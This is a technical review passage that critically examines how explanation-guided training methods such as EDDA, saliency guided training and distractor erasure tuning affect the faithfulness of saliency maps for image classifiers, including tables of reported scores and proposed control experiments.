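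Accuracy fell in three of the four settings, most on VOC with ResNet-50, by 8.09 points. Li and colleagues call the loss acceptable for a method that aims for faithfulness, and suggest a trade-off, since simple models are easier to explain but less accurate. The trade-off explains little here, because EDDA doesn't simplify the network's architecture. A more direct explanation is that the network was trained partly on images with large black areas, which never occur in the ordinary test set.

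The two versions of the paper suggest that most of the gain came from imask copies, assuming the mask formulas are mistakes and the descriptions are right. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-50, Drop% fell from 96.18 to 86.09 in the earlier version, which used only imask copies, and from 96.15 to 82.22 in the final version, which used both imask and umask copies. With VGG-16, Drop% was 87.80 with imask copies only and 88.15 with both. The comparison is rough because the earlier version replaced the original image with the masked one instead of adding a copy, and used a different threshold for VGG-16.

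Covering the salient region in training makes that region more sufficient, which may seem odd. One explanation is that a network trained on partial objects becomes more confident whenever it sees part of an object, including the part that Grad-CAM marks. Alternatively, the network may just have become used to black areas. Li and colleagues had the first explanation in mind in the earlier version, where they showed that maps of cars and people covered more of the object after EDDA training. They argued that a pedestrian detector that relies on only part of the body is dangerous. Getting a classifier to use more of the object is a reasonable aim, but it is different from making the maps more faithful, since a map that highlighted only part of the body may have described the old classifier correctly. The title changed from improving the "alignment" of model and explanation in the earlier version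 to improving "explanation faithfulness" in the final one.

The example images provide weaker evidence than the scores. The EDDA network still recognised a whale, a mushroom and a motorcycle after masking, but these were training images, so it may have trained on almost identical masked copies of them. In a test photograph from VOC, the maps for "person" marked parts of a car or bicycle in the networks trained with other methods, but only the person in the EDDA network. This suggests that the map changed, but it may not have become more faithful. The other networks may well have been using the vehicles to recognise people, and if so, their maps were faithful in marking them.

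Li and colleagues also followed individual images through training. When they masked the region of a photograph of a man that the saliency map marked as important, the network labelled the rest "man" after 50 passes through the data, "woman" after 100 and "skyscraper" after 150 and 200. The map for this image gradually became better at marking the region the network relied on, but the deletion scores show that this example was not typical.

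### Insertion, deletion and the ordering gap

Li and colleagues report insertion and deletion scores in an appendix, using either black or a blurred copy of the image as the fill. Each cell gives the score for ordinary training, then for EDDA, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ordering gaps in the last column are calculated from their averages and do not appear in the paper.

| Fill, dataset and network | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Ordering gap |
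|---|---|---|---|
| Black, CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 22.36 → 39.77 | 27.30 → 46.08 | 4.94 → 6.31 |
| Black, CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 22.58 → 42.52 | 36.30 → 53.34 | 13.72 → 10.82 |
| Black, VOC, ResNet-50 | 27.16 → 34.44 | 78.25 → 79.45 | 51.09 → 45.01 |
| Black, VOC, VGG-16 | 23.01 → 48.23 | 77.53 → 92.06 | 54.52 → 43.83 |
| Blur, CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 32.63 → 40.28 | 39.64 → 47.32 | 7.01 → 7.04 |
| Blur, CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 31.17 → 38.51 | 45.60 → 48.85 | 14.43 → 10.34 |
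| Blur, VOC, ResNet-50 | 56.03 → 38.53 | 89.89 → 82.81 | 33.86 → 44.28 |
| Blur, VOC, VGG-16 | 38.90 → 44.02 | 90.98 → 91.64 | 52.08 → 47.62 |

Insertion and deletion scores both rose in seven of the eight rows and both fell in the other. If only the maps had become more accurate, insertion should have risen and deletion should have fallen. The fact that both scores moved in the same direction suggests that the main change was in how well the network handles incomplete images.

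Li and colleagues expected the worse deletion scores because, they explain, training on masked images makes the network better at recognising partial images, so its confidence stays high even when the salient region is missing. This explanation is convincing, but it applies equally to the scores that improved. A network that is better at recognising partial images will also be more confident when it sees only the salient region, which raises insertion and lowers Drop%. One can't attribute the worse scores to better recognition of partial images and the improved scores to more faithful maps without evidence that separates the two effects.

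The average of the insertion and deletion scores roughly measures a network's tolerance of missing pixels, because reversing the map's ranking swaps the two scores and leaves their average unchanged. With black fill, the average rose for ResNet-50 and VGG-16 by 18.1 and 18.5 points on CIFAR-100, and by 4.2 and 19.9 on VOC. With blur, it rose by 7.7 and 5.3 points on CIFAR-100, while on VOC it fell by 12.3 for ResNet-50 and rose by 2.9 for VGG-16. EDDA blacks out pixels in training, so the larger increases with black fill are what one would expect if the networks had become used to black areas in particular.

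Most of the apparent improvement disappears when measured by the ordering gap, which cancels any equal rise in both curves. The gap fell in five of the eight rows and rose in three, once by only 0.03. On VOC with VGG-16, where Drop% improved the most, the gap with black fill fell by 10.69 points because confidence rose more when the salient regions were missing than when they were present.

The confidence intervals are for the separate scores, so the exact uncertainty of the gap is unknown. The gap's fall of 6.08 on VOC with ResNet-50 and black fill is doubtful, since EDDA's deletion score alone has an interval of ±4.41. The larger fall with VGG-16 is harder to attribute to chance. However, the gap could also have narrowed without the maps becoming less accurate, if the classifier became more tolerant or learned to use redundant evidence.

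The strongest result in EDDA's favour is on VOC with ResNet-50 and blur, where the gap rose by 10.42. Tolerance to black areas can't explain this. The maps may have become better at finding what the network uses, but the EDDA network was also less tolerant of blur than the ordinary one. This alone could have widened the gap, as when the tolerant classifier in the four-patch example becomes an ordinary one. The ordinary network was so confident on blurred images that even its deletion score was 56.03, which left little room between the two curves. This was also the setting in which the EDDA network lost eight points of accuracy.

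On CIFAR-100, the gap for ResNet-50 before EDDA training was only 4.94 points with black fill and 7.01 with blur, compared with an average of zero for a random ranking. By this measure, the Grad-CAM maps that EDDA used to build its masks were only slightly informative. This may be partly because the maps were coarse. VGG-16 produces a 14 by 14 grid for a 224-pixel image, so it would produce only a 2 by 2 grid for a 32-pixel CIFAR image. Li and colleagues mention resizing for the VOC images only. If the CIFAR maps were that coarse, EDDA trained the network on images with a large, imprecisely placed black area.

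### What the random explainer controls for

The random explainer is meant to show that the choice of mask matters, and at first sight it does. Networks trained with random masks had about the same Drop% as ordinary networks on CIFAR-100, and a higher one on VOC. If masked training lowered Drop% whatever the mask, random masks should have lowered it too.

But the random explainer's masks look very different from those in the test. It scores each pixel independently, so a threshold of 0.5 blacks out about half of the pixels, scattered over the whole image. Grad-CAM marks connected regions, and the Drop% test blacks out everything except one or a few of them. Brocki and Chung found that training with one erased rectangle per image did not prepare a network for scattered gaps. Training with scattered gaps may likewise not prepare a network for large connected ones.

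The insertion and deletion scores support this. With black fill on CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 averaged 24.8 across the two scores with both ordinary training and the random explainer, and 42.9 with EDDA. On VOC, the averages were lower with the random explainer than with ordinary training. The control therefore did not make the networks more tolerant of the kind of mask used in the test, so it can't show how far tolerance alone would have lowered Drop%. But it rules out the simpler explanation that training on any images with black pixels is enough.

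The control may also have trained the network on a different number of masked copies. A copy enters the batch only if the network still recognises it, and an image with half its pixels missing at random may fail that test more often than one with a single large gap. Li and colleagues do not report how many copies each method added.

A stricter control would mask each training image using the Grad-CAM map of a different image. The masks would have the same shapes and sizes as EDDA's but would not mark the parts that matter in the images they cover. The number of copies would also have to match. If a network trained this way reached a Drop% near 82 on CIFAR-100, practice with large black areas would explain the gain. If its Drop% stayed near 96, the position of the masks would matter. Photographs tend to show the object near the centre, so a borrowed mask will often cover part of the right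 region by accident. Taking the mask from an image of a different class would remove any hint about the class that the mask's outline contains.

Exchanging the maps after training would separate the two explanations more directly, without training more networks. One would mask the test images using the ordinary network's maps, give them to the EDDA network, and compare its Drop% with the score for its own maps. If the scores were about equal, the improvement would come from the classifier. If the EDDA network's own maps did much better, they would contain something the ordinary network's maps lacked. This might be a clearer outline of the object rather than a more faithful record of the classifier's reasons, as with the maps in Srinivas and Fleuret's exchange. The published results for EDDA always score a network with its own maps.

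### Training with one explainer and testing with another

If EDDA made a classifier easier to explain in general, explanations from a method not used in training should improve too. Li and colleagues tested this in the earlier version. They trained networks with either Grad-CAM or the input gradient and scored each network with both. They also added a third dataset, Oxford-IIIT Pet, which contains photographs of cat and dog breeds. They started from networks already trained on ImageNet and averaged the results of three runs.

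The table shows Drop% before and after EDDA training with Grad-CAM. The gradient maps had no part in that training.

| Dataset and network | Drop% with Grad-CAM maps | Drop% with gradient maps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 96.18 → 86.09 | 97.97 → 96.68 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 93.43 → 87.80 | 97.71 → 95.63 |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 52.59 → 37.89 | 96.96 → 81.96 |
| VOC, VGG-16 | 40.84 → 9.05 | 95.93 → 91.56 |
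| Pets, ResNet-50 | 46.70 → 29.53 | 96.13 → 94.94 |
| Pets, VGG-16 | 43.90 → 21.88 | 91.28 → 91.99 |

On average, Drop% improved by 16.9 points for Grad-CAM maps and by 3.9 points for gradient maps. Most of the average improvement for gradient maps comes from one setting, VOC with ResNet-50, where they improved by 15 points, more than when the researchers trained that network with gradient maps. In the other five settings, the change ranged from an improvement of 4.4 points to a loss of 0.7. The 4.4-point improvement, on VOC with VGG-16, may be unrelated to explanations, because CutMix and MixUp also lowered Drop% for gradient maps there by about five points each.

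Training with gradient maps helped Grad-CAM even less. Drop% improved in all six settings when measured with gradient maps, by 2.6 to 14.3 points, but when measured with Grad-CAM maps it got slightly worse in four settings and improved in two.

Li and colleagues describe EDDA as independent of the explainer because it works with either one. The table supports this in that each explainer's score improved when the network trained on that explainer's masks, but an engineer who trained a network with Grad-CAM could not expect better gradient maps. This pattern fits the view that a network adapts to the kind of mask it trained on, since gradient maps mark scattered pixels and Grad-CAM marks regions. If the network had learned to rely on clearer evidence, one might have expected both explainers' scores to improve.

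This is still not proof, because gradient maps started with a Drop% above 90, and an image that keeps only 15% of its pixels in scattered places may be unrecognisable however well those pixels are chosen. The test could then miss a real improvement in the gradient maps. The ordering gaps for these maps, or a test that removes small square patches instead of single pixels, would have been more informative.

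### Publication and later methods

EDDA appears to have remained a preprint, and no independent group seems to have replicated its results. In the final version, Li and colleagues state that they had also submitted the paper to the main NeurIPS 2021 conference. XAI4Debugging, a workshop at that conference on using explanations to debug models, required this statement for papers submitted to both, so they may have prepared this version for the workshop. The workshop's list of accepted papers does not include it. Li and colleagues list the lack of suitable comparisons as a limitation, because they knew of no other augmentation method that used explanations to improve faithfulness.

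EDDA is easy to confuse with the method that Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2021) presented at the main conference in *Explanation-based Data Augmentation for Image Classification*. They use explanations to identify concepts that caused misclassifications, then add new images to cover cases that are rare in the training data. Their method does not mask images.

*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) describes a later method that trains on images similar to imask copies. The paper gives the example of a network that recognises a swan by its head and fails when the head is hidden, although the neck and wings are still visible. The method covers the regions on which the prediction depends and trains the network to give the original label anyway, so that the classifier can do without any single region. By definition, such a classifier gives every partial map a worse comprehensiveness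 score. The paper presents the method as a way to improve accuracy and robustness, and claims no gain in faithfulness.

They also choose masks differently from EDDA. For a photograph of a goose, they pick a similar class, such as "coot", from the network's other high-scoring answers. A greedy search then finds regions whose removal raises the score for "coot" relative to "goose". They keep masks that bring the two scores close together while leaving the goose recognisable, and fill the gaps with a mixture of blur, average colour and coarse image content instead of black. The network therefore trains on images it is close to misclassifying. EDDA adds an imask copy whenever the network still classifies it correctly, even if the network does so easily and has little to learn from the copy.

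Chen and colleagues report that a vision transformer's accuracy rose by 5.70% on ImageNet and by 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes. EDDA mostly lowered accuracy. The results show that training on images without their salient regions doesn't always lower accuracy, but the studies used different networks and data, so the comparison doesn't show which difference between the methods was responsible.

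They also object to guiding training with gradient-based maps such as Grad-CAM's, because such maps are only weakly faithful and may miss the real basis of a decision. The objection is more serious for EDDA, which aims to make the maps faithful. If the maps are poor at the start, the masks are poor too, and the umask rule discards the copies that would reveal this. A search that tests the effect of removing each region does not rely on gradients, but it requires many more runs of the classifier for every training image.

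Some of the researchers who developed EDDA also used saliency maps to choose masks for contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar internal representations to related images. Here too, the training method can affect the explanations even without the masks. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports more reliable explanations from networks trained with a version that treats images of the same class as related. Explanation-based masks should therefore be compared with contrastive training that uses ordinary augmentation to measure their added effect.

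*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) describes the method most similar to EDDA. It masks only the features with low gradients and adds a term to the training objective to keep the network's output the same before and after masking. The method has a counterpart to EDDA's umask copies but not to its imask copies, so it avoids the conflict with comprehensiveness but does not resolve the question of tolerance.

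## Saliency guided training and distractor erasure tuning

EDDA treats masked copies of training images as extra examples. Two other methods mask part of an image and directly penalise the resulting change in the network's output. Saliency guided training (2021) does this while a network learns to classify. Distractor erasure tuning (2023) starts with a trained network and also penalises departures from its original predictions.

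### Masking the pixels with the lowest gradients

Ismail, Corrada Bravo and Feizi proposed saliency guided training in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*. If a gradient map is faithful, they argue, irrelevant pixels should have gradients close to zero. In ordinary networks the gradients over the background are often noisy, and the training is meant to quiet them. For each small batch of images, it does the following:

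1. Compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel.
2. Sort the pixels by gradient and replace the lowest fraction $k$ with random values from the range of the colour channel.
3. Run the original image $x$ and the masked copy $\tilde x$ through the network.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x), y) + \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x) \,\|\, f(\tilde x)\big)$$

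Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss for the label $y$, and $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ was 1 in all the experiments. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two lists of probabilities are the same:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_c P_c(x) \log \frac{P_c(x)}{P_c(\tilde x)}$$

Suppose the network gives "fish" 0.9 and "bird" 0.1 for a photograph of a fish, but 0.6 and 0.4 for the masked copy. The classification loss is $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.226, so about two-thirds of the total loss comes from the divergence.

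Every masked copy counts towards the loss, including those that EDDA would discard because the network no longer recognises them. So if a map wrongly gives the fish low gradients, masking the fish changes the output, and the next update reduces that change. But the update can do this by making the network depend less on the fish, which changes the classifier to match the map rather than the map to match the classifier.

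Saliency guided training can entrench a shortcut. If a network relies on the water around a fish early in training and has low gradients on the fish, the penalty trains it to keep its output steady when noise replaces the fish. The classification loss won't prevent this as long as the water is enough to predict the label. The final saliency map may then be faithful to the classifier, even though the training has helped to make the classifier worse.

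The random fill encourages the network to lower its gradients, since the values of the masked pixels are unpredictable. However, noise is easy to tell from an ordinary background, so the network could instead learn to ignore pixels that look like noise while remaining sensitive to small changes in the real image. Its gradient maps would then stay the same.

The formula sorts the gradients by signed value, so the most strongly negative ones go first. Yet Ismail and colleagues say strongly negative gradients mark informative pixels, so they probably meant to sort by absolute value. They also say that $k$ should depend on how much of an image is irrelevant, and should be larger for MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits are mostly black background. In the experiments, they used 50% for all three image datasets. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

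| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | Saliency guided training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| BIRD (260 species), VGG-16 | 96.6% | 96.9% |

The method reduced accuracy only slightly here, and by much less than EDDA did in its worst setting. In *SaliencyDecor*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) found a larger drop, from 94.59% to 92.77%, when they ran the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Guided training is also slow. On CIFAR-10 it took about 155 minutes (124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each), compared with about 47 minutes for ordinary training (118 passes at about 24 seconds each). Storing the masked copies doubles the memory needed.

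### Removing pixels from handwritten digits

Ismail and colleagues tested the maps by removing the most salient pixels from MNIST images and recording how far the network's accuracy fell. For gradient maps, the area under the accuracy curve was 3,360 with ordinary training and 1,818 with guided training, where lower is better. If both axes run from 0 to 100, as seems likely from the size of these numbers, accuracy during removal averaged about 34% and 18%. Using guided training only to fine-tune an already trained network gave an area of 2,259. Guided training also made accuracy fall faster with the other gradient-based saliency methods they tried.

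In training, noise replaced the pixels with the lowest gradients, whereas the test blacked out the most salient ones. Training on masked images would be expected to keep accuracy high for longer and so make the area larger, as it did with EDDA's deletion scores. Greater tolerance of masking therefore can't explain the improvement.

A loss of redundancy could improve a classifier's deletion score. In the example of the fish's head and tail, the classifier that needed the head scored better than the one that could use either part, even though both had the same map. Saliency guided training may make a network more like the classifier that needed the head, because it teaches the network to do without half of each image. A map of the head alone then shows everything the network uses, which helps anyone reading it. But this gain comes from simplifying the classifier, which then fails more easily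 when something covers the head.

Removing random pixels from the images given to each network would show how much more fragile the guided network had become. Ismail and colleagues plotted a random baseline, but they list areas under the curve only for gradient maps, so readers can't subtract the effect of fragility from those areas.

They chose black because it is the background of every MNIST image, and they regard it as the only fill known to carry no information. On an ordinary network, filling with the average pixel value gave a different curve, and so did remove and retrain. They concluded that removal tests may be unreliable unless the uninformative fill is known, and did not run one on photographs. Even on MNIST, black can carry information because black pixels help distinguish digits. For example, a black gap in the left side of an 8 can turn it into a 3.

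On CIFAR-10 and BIRD, the maps looked cleaner and highlighted the object more often, and most gradients were near zero with a few far from it. This shows that the maps became sparser. For these datasets, nobody measured whether the network had stopped using the pixels that went dark, so it is unclear whether the maps also became more faithful.

### Results on text and artificial time series

The method did better than EDDA at improving sufficiency and comprehensiveness together. On film reviews explained with Integrated Gradients, comprehensiveness rose from 0.265 to 0.306, and the sufficiency score, where lower is better, fell from 0.054 to 0.002. Results were weaker on two other text datasets, where randomly chosen words had a better sufficiency score than the words any explainer selected, with or without guided training.

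Ismail and colleagues also tested guided training on ten artificial time-series datasets, where only a known set of entries is informative, shifting up for one class and down for the other. They compared the entries each map highlighted with the informative ones, so the score does not depend on how well a network tolerates masking. Across four architectures and six explainers, guided training improved average precision (the share of highlighted entries that are informative) in 16 of the 24 combinations and recall (the share of informative entries that are highlighted) in 18.

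The benefit depended heavily on the architecture. For a convolutional network, precision improved with all six explainers, but for a transformer it improved with only one. The supplement describes recall for transformers as improved, although average recall rose with only two explainers and fell with four. The masking fraction varied from 2% to 90% across combinations of dataset and architecture. An engineer working with ordinary photographs has no list of informative pixels to tune this fraction against.

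### Signal and distractor

Distractor erasure tuning begins with a definition of the correct map. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, divide each image into a signal, which helps to predict the label, and a distractor, which does not. Let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for every pixel in the signal and a 0 elsewhere. It must satisfy

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x \odot m), \qquad p\big(y \mid x \odot (1 - m)\big) = p(y)$$

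and be the smallest mask that does. The left condition means that the signal alone predicts the label as well as the whole image does. The right one means that the rest of the image gives no information about the label. In photographs of fish, the fish belongs to the signal, and so does the water if it helps to predict the label. If there are two redundant fish, both belong to it, because either one left in the distractor would still reveal the label. A suppressor variable belongs to it as well, since the label is harder to predict without it.

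The signal is a property of the dataset and consists of what a classifier could use, which may be more than a particular classifier does use. If a network recognises fish only by the water, a faithful map would leave out part of the signal. Bhalla and colleagues remove this difference in theory by considering an ideal classifier whose probabilities match the true ones. They expect an accurate network to come close to this ideal, but a network can be highly accurate on its test set while ignoring evidence that duplicates what it already uses.

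Their explainer looks for the smallest mask that leaves the output almost unchanged when a fill $q$ replaces everything outside it:

$$\min_m \|m\|_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q} \big\| f\big(m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot q\big) - f(x) \big\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

Here $\|m\|_0$ is the number of pixels kept, and $Q$ is the distribution the fill is drawn from, such as plain colours near the dataset's average.

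Suppose a network that tells cows from camels ignores the sky, but filling the sky with grey confuses it because its training images had no grey skies. The smallest mask that preserves its output then has to keep the sky, so the map marks the sky as important. If the network could ignore the grey, the mask could leave the sky out. Bhalla and colleagues call a network robust to a fill if no other fill would give smaller masks on average. They prove that for an ideal classifier with this property, the smallest masks are exactly the signal, provided that the signal has no redundant parts. This condition excludes images with two redundant fish, where one fish is enough to preserve the output but the signal contains both. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that robustness is necessary, because the masks are wrong without it.

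The intuition about the grey sky is sound, but the theorem seems to need another assumption. An ideal classifier is correct on real photographs, but it could do anything with grey images that have a hole in them. It might take a single visible patch on the left to mean "cow" and one on the right to mean "camel". One patch would then preserve every output, and the map would be much smaller than the signal. The proof doesn't cover this case because it treats the smallest mask as the true one. The problem could also occur in practice, because the method adjusts the network and the masks together, and Rong and colleagues found that the shape of a mask can reveal the class.

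### Adjusting the masks and the network in turn

Bhalla and colleagues alternate between finding the masks and tuning the network, since neither the right masks nor the robust network is known at the start. Let $f_b$ be the original network, $f_v$ the copy they tune, and $x_m$ the image after masking and filling.

1. Copy the original network, and give each training image a mask that keeps everything.
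2. Hold the network fixed and adjust the masks to reduce
$$\|m\|_1 + \lambda_1 \|f_v(x) - f_v(x_m)\|_1$$
3. Round the masks to zeros and ones, with a set share of zeros.
4. Hold the masks fixed and train the network to reduce
$$\|f_v(x) - f_v(x_m)\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|f_b(x) - f_v(x)\|_1$$
5. Repeat from step 2, masking more of each image every time.

The objective for the masks rewards small masks that preserve the output. The objective for the network has one term that penalises changes under masking and another that penalises disagreement with the original network. For example, the original network might give a photograph 0.90 for "fish" and 0.10 for "bird". If the tuned network gives 0.88 and 0.12 for the photograph, and 0.70 and 0.30 for its masked copy, the first term is 0.36 and the second is 0.04. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ were both 1.

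Tuning needs no labels because the original network's outputs are the targets. Bhalla and colleagues got similar results on a digit dataset when they tuned with 1,500 unlabelled images instead of the full training set. The masks consist of blocks rather than single pixels, which makes them easier to read. Blocks eight pixels wide did best in removal tests.

### Tests against a known signal

Bhalla and colleagues used ResNet-18 networks and two datasets with a known signal. Hard MNIST places a digit on a coloured background with smaller digits and patches of noise around it. The other dataset has chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, with a barely visible patch of noise added to every normal scan. When they added the patch to the pneumonia scans instead, the original network's accuracy fell from 100% to zero, so the network was relying on the patch.

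The table shows how much each map's top pixels overlap with the signal. Each map may mark as many pixels as the signal contains, and the score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one. FullGrad is a gradient-based explainer that also accounts for the constants a network adds at each layer.

| Explainer | Hard MNIST | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor erasure tuning | 0.461 | 0.821 |
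| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.528 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.045 |
| Input gradient | 0.117 | 0.017 |

A score of 0.461 means that roughly 63% of the marked pixels lie on the digit, and 0.821 means that about 90% lie on the noise patch. These scores do not depend on how the network reacts to masks, so they are better evidence than a removal test. They also suggest that the masks do not merely encode the class, at least for these two datasets. But B-cos networks, whose architecture makes them easier to interpret, scored 0.465 on Hard MNIST, so tuning did no better than they did on that dataset.

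The removal tests are harder to interpret because they closely resemble the training. Bhalla and colleagues masked the least salient pixels with the average colour of the dataset, and tuning had already trained the network to ignore areas masked this way. They measured this effect by removing the true distractor from the images given to both networks. On Hard MNIST, the original network's output changed by 0.107 and the tuned network's by 0.027. Both networks were tested with the same, perfectly correct map, so the tuned network would have scored better even if its own maps had not improved.

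They also used the tuned network's maps to mask images for the original network, a test that is missing for EDDA. These maps generally did better than gradient-based ones. The original network's tolerance had not changed, so the maps contain useful information about which pixels it needs. The test doesn't show whether tuning was responsible, because the maps come from a direct search for masks that preserve the output, and such a search might also do better than gradients on an untuned network. Running the same search on the original network would settle this, but the published comparisons don't include it.

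On a third dataset, photographs of celebrities' faces sorted by hair colour, the signal is unknown. When Bhalla and colleagues masked 80% of each image, the tuned network's accuracy was 96.0% if they started with the least salient part, 58.7% if they masked at random, and 33.9% if they started with the most salient part. The last figure is about what guessing among three equally common hair colours would give, so the tuned network clearly hadn't learned to cope with every kind of mask. For grey hair, the maps also marked wrinkles and bow ties, which the researchers had not expected.

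### Does the tuned network explain the original one?

The tuned network predicted the same label as the original for 99.6% of the Hard MNIST images, all the X-rays and 99.5% of the faces. Bhalla and colleagues take this as evidence that the tuned network is faithful to the original, and that its saliency maps therefore explain both networks.

When two networks assign the same labels, that is only weak evidence that they use the same features. If every fish in the data is in water, a network that uses the water and one that uses the fish will agree on every test image. Tuning could turn the first into the second, because the objective compares the original and tuned networks only on complete images, where they would agree, and rewards the tuned network for keeping its output when the water is erased. An engineer would then see a saliency map that highlights the fish and conclude that the original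 network was sound, although that network would still fail on a fish at a market stall.

The tuned and original networks agree on ordinary images but differ on others. Both were right on over 96% of the clean Hard MNIST images, but with strong random noise added, the tuned network was right 61% of the time and the original 17.6%. A removal test or a change of background also gives both networks images unlike the ordinary ones.

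The X-rays are the most favourable case. The original network relied entirely on the noise patch, the tuned network agreed with the original on every scan, and the maps marked the patch. One could strengthen this evidence by also testing the tuned network with the patch moved to the pneumonia scans. If its accuracy also fell to zero, the two networks would agree even where the patch and the disease indicate different labels. The same check would work for any shortcut one already suspects.

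Maps of a tuned copy can still be more informative than maps of the original. Bhalla and colleagues trained networks whose gradients pointed to an arbitrary area in the top left corner while their accuracy stayed the same. Manipulating the X-ray network this way cut FullGrad's overlap with the noise patch from 0.528 to 0.004. Tuning raised it to 0.631, and the tuned network still agreed with the manipulated one on every scan. Someone auditing such a network would learn more from the tuned copy's maps, if they treated them as hypotheses to test on the original.

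The difficulty disappears if the tuned network replaces the original in service. With agreement above 99%, users would notice little difference on ordinary images.

### Correcting the classifier, and later variants

Distractor erasure tuning is meant to leave the classifier's behaviour unchanged, whereas other methods use explanations to change it. In CAIPI, an interactive method (Teso and Kersting, 2019), a person sees a prediction together with its explanation. If the prediction is right for the wrong reason, the person marks the features that should not matter, and the method adds counterexamples to the training data. These are copies in which the marked features have different values but the label is the same. For the fish classifier, they would be fish with something other than water around them. If the correction succeeds, the classifier stops using the water, so a map that showed the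 water beforehand was faithful. Such methods need someone to identify the wrong features, and Ismail and colleagues wanted to avoid this annotation. Saliency guided training does not use it, so the method can make a map sparser but cannot determine whether the remaining features are the right ones.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, adapt the method to remove shortcuts without annotations. They replace the pixels that have the lowest gradients with random values, then change the masked image slightly in the direction that most increases the classification loss, and penalise the difference between the outputs for the original and the altered image. They keep the sign when ranking gradients because they expect strongly negative gradients to mark background objects that mislead the network.

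They trained a ResNet-18 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and tested it on scans from the same collection and from elsewhere. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that the network scores a random positive scan above a random negative one. With ordinary training, the AUC was 0.82 on the familiar collection and 0.75 on the external one. With the new method, it was 0.80 and 0.82. The external set was easier in one respect, because its negative scans came from healthy people and not from patients with other lung diseases. Saliency masking added little. Averaged over both collections, the AUC was 0.79 without masking and between 0.79 and 0.81 with masking fractions from 5% to 20%. The evidence about the maps is a few examples in which the highlights fell inside the lungs, where radiologists had marked the disease in some of the examples, and this tests whether the maps are plausible, not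 whether they are faithful.

ExCon (2021), the contrastive method that some of EDDA's developers built on saliency masks, trains a network to represent images with similar content and similar explanations in similar ways. Its developers report better accuracy and explanation quality than with ordinary supervised contrastive learning on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. However, only ExCon's network trains on masks drawn from saliency maps, so any explanation score that involves masking may favour it. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* reports that ordinary supervised contrastive learning adds little or no computation.

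The most recent variant, SaliencyDecor, comes from Karkehabadi and colleagues, some of whom had already tried two other ways of choosing the masks in 2024. They blame noisy maps on correlations between a network's internal features. Their method keeps the penalty on changes under masking and adds a step called whitening, which makes the features $z$ uncorrelated:

$$\tilde z = \Sigma^{-1/2} (z - \mu)$$

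Here $\mu$ is the average of the features over a batch and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Another term in the loss penalises any remaining correlation.

The explanation for the noise is incomplete. Suppose a network computes the same feature twice and averages the two copies to get the class score. Each copy receives half of the gradient, but backpropagation adds the halves together on the way to the pixels, so the saliency map is the same as with a single copy. Correlated features therefore don't necessarily blur the map, and if whitening helps, it must do so in some other way.

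On MNIST, the area under the accuracy curve was 5,353 with ordinary training, 4,459 with saliency guided training and 3,707 with SaliencyDecor. Saliency guided training reduced the area by 17% in this study and by 46% in the original one, so how much it helps seems to depend on the network and settings. The lower area for SaliencyDecor could again mean better maps or a more fragile network, and Karkehabadi and colleagues don't report the area for random removal. They judged the maps on the other datasets by eye.

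The new method did avoid the loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it reached 95.12% with a quarter of the pixels masked, slightly more than ordinary training, while a network with whitening but no masking reached only 81.40%. Masking more pixels made little difference, with accuracy at 94.75% for half and 94.96% for three-quarters. Karkehabadi and colleagues preferred a quarter based on these figures, but accuracy doesn't establish which fraction is best for the maps.

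## What ordinary augmentation and adversarial training do to saliency maps

EDDA, saliency guided training and distractor erasure tuning all use explanations to change a classifier, so the natural comparison is with training methods that don't. If one of those methods raises a faithfulness score as much as EDDA does, then little of EDDA's gain comes from the saliency maps it used to choose its masks. Brocki and Chung have already shown that random masks can do this, but most ordinary augmentation is designed to improve accuracy or robustness, not saliency maps.

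### MixUp, CutMix and the localisation scores

MixUp blends two training images and their labels. With a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the new image and label are

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1 - \lambda) x_2, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_1 + (1 - \lambda) y_2$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.7 and the first image shows a fish and the second a bird, the label is 70% "fish" and 30% "bird". CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from the bird photograph over the fish photograph and sets the label by area. If the rectangle covers 30% of the image, the label is 30% "bird", even if the rectangle contains only sky.

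In *Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation on Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Won, Bae and Kim (2023) tested both methods and three related ones. SaliencyMix pastes the most conspicuous part of an image, found by a separate algorithm that doesn't use the classifier. RecursiveMix pastes images that are themselves mixtures, and PixMix blends an image with patterns such as fractals but keeps the original label. The researchers trained MobileNetV2 networks on CIFAR-10 and used published ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. They explained each network's predictions with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and IBA, which adds noise to a network's feature maps to find the regions its prediction depends on.

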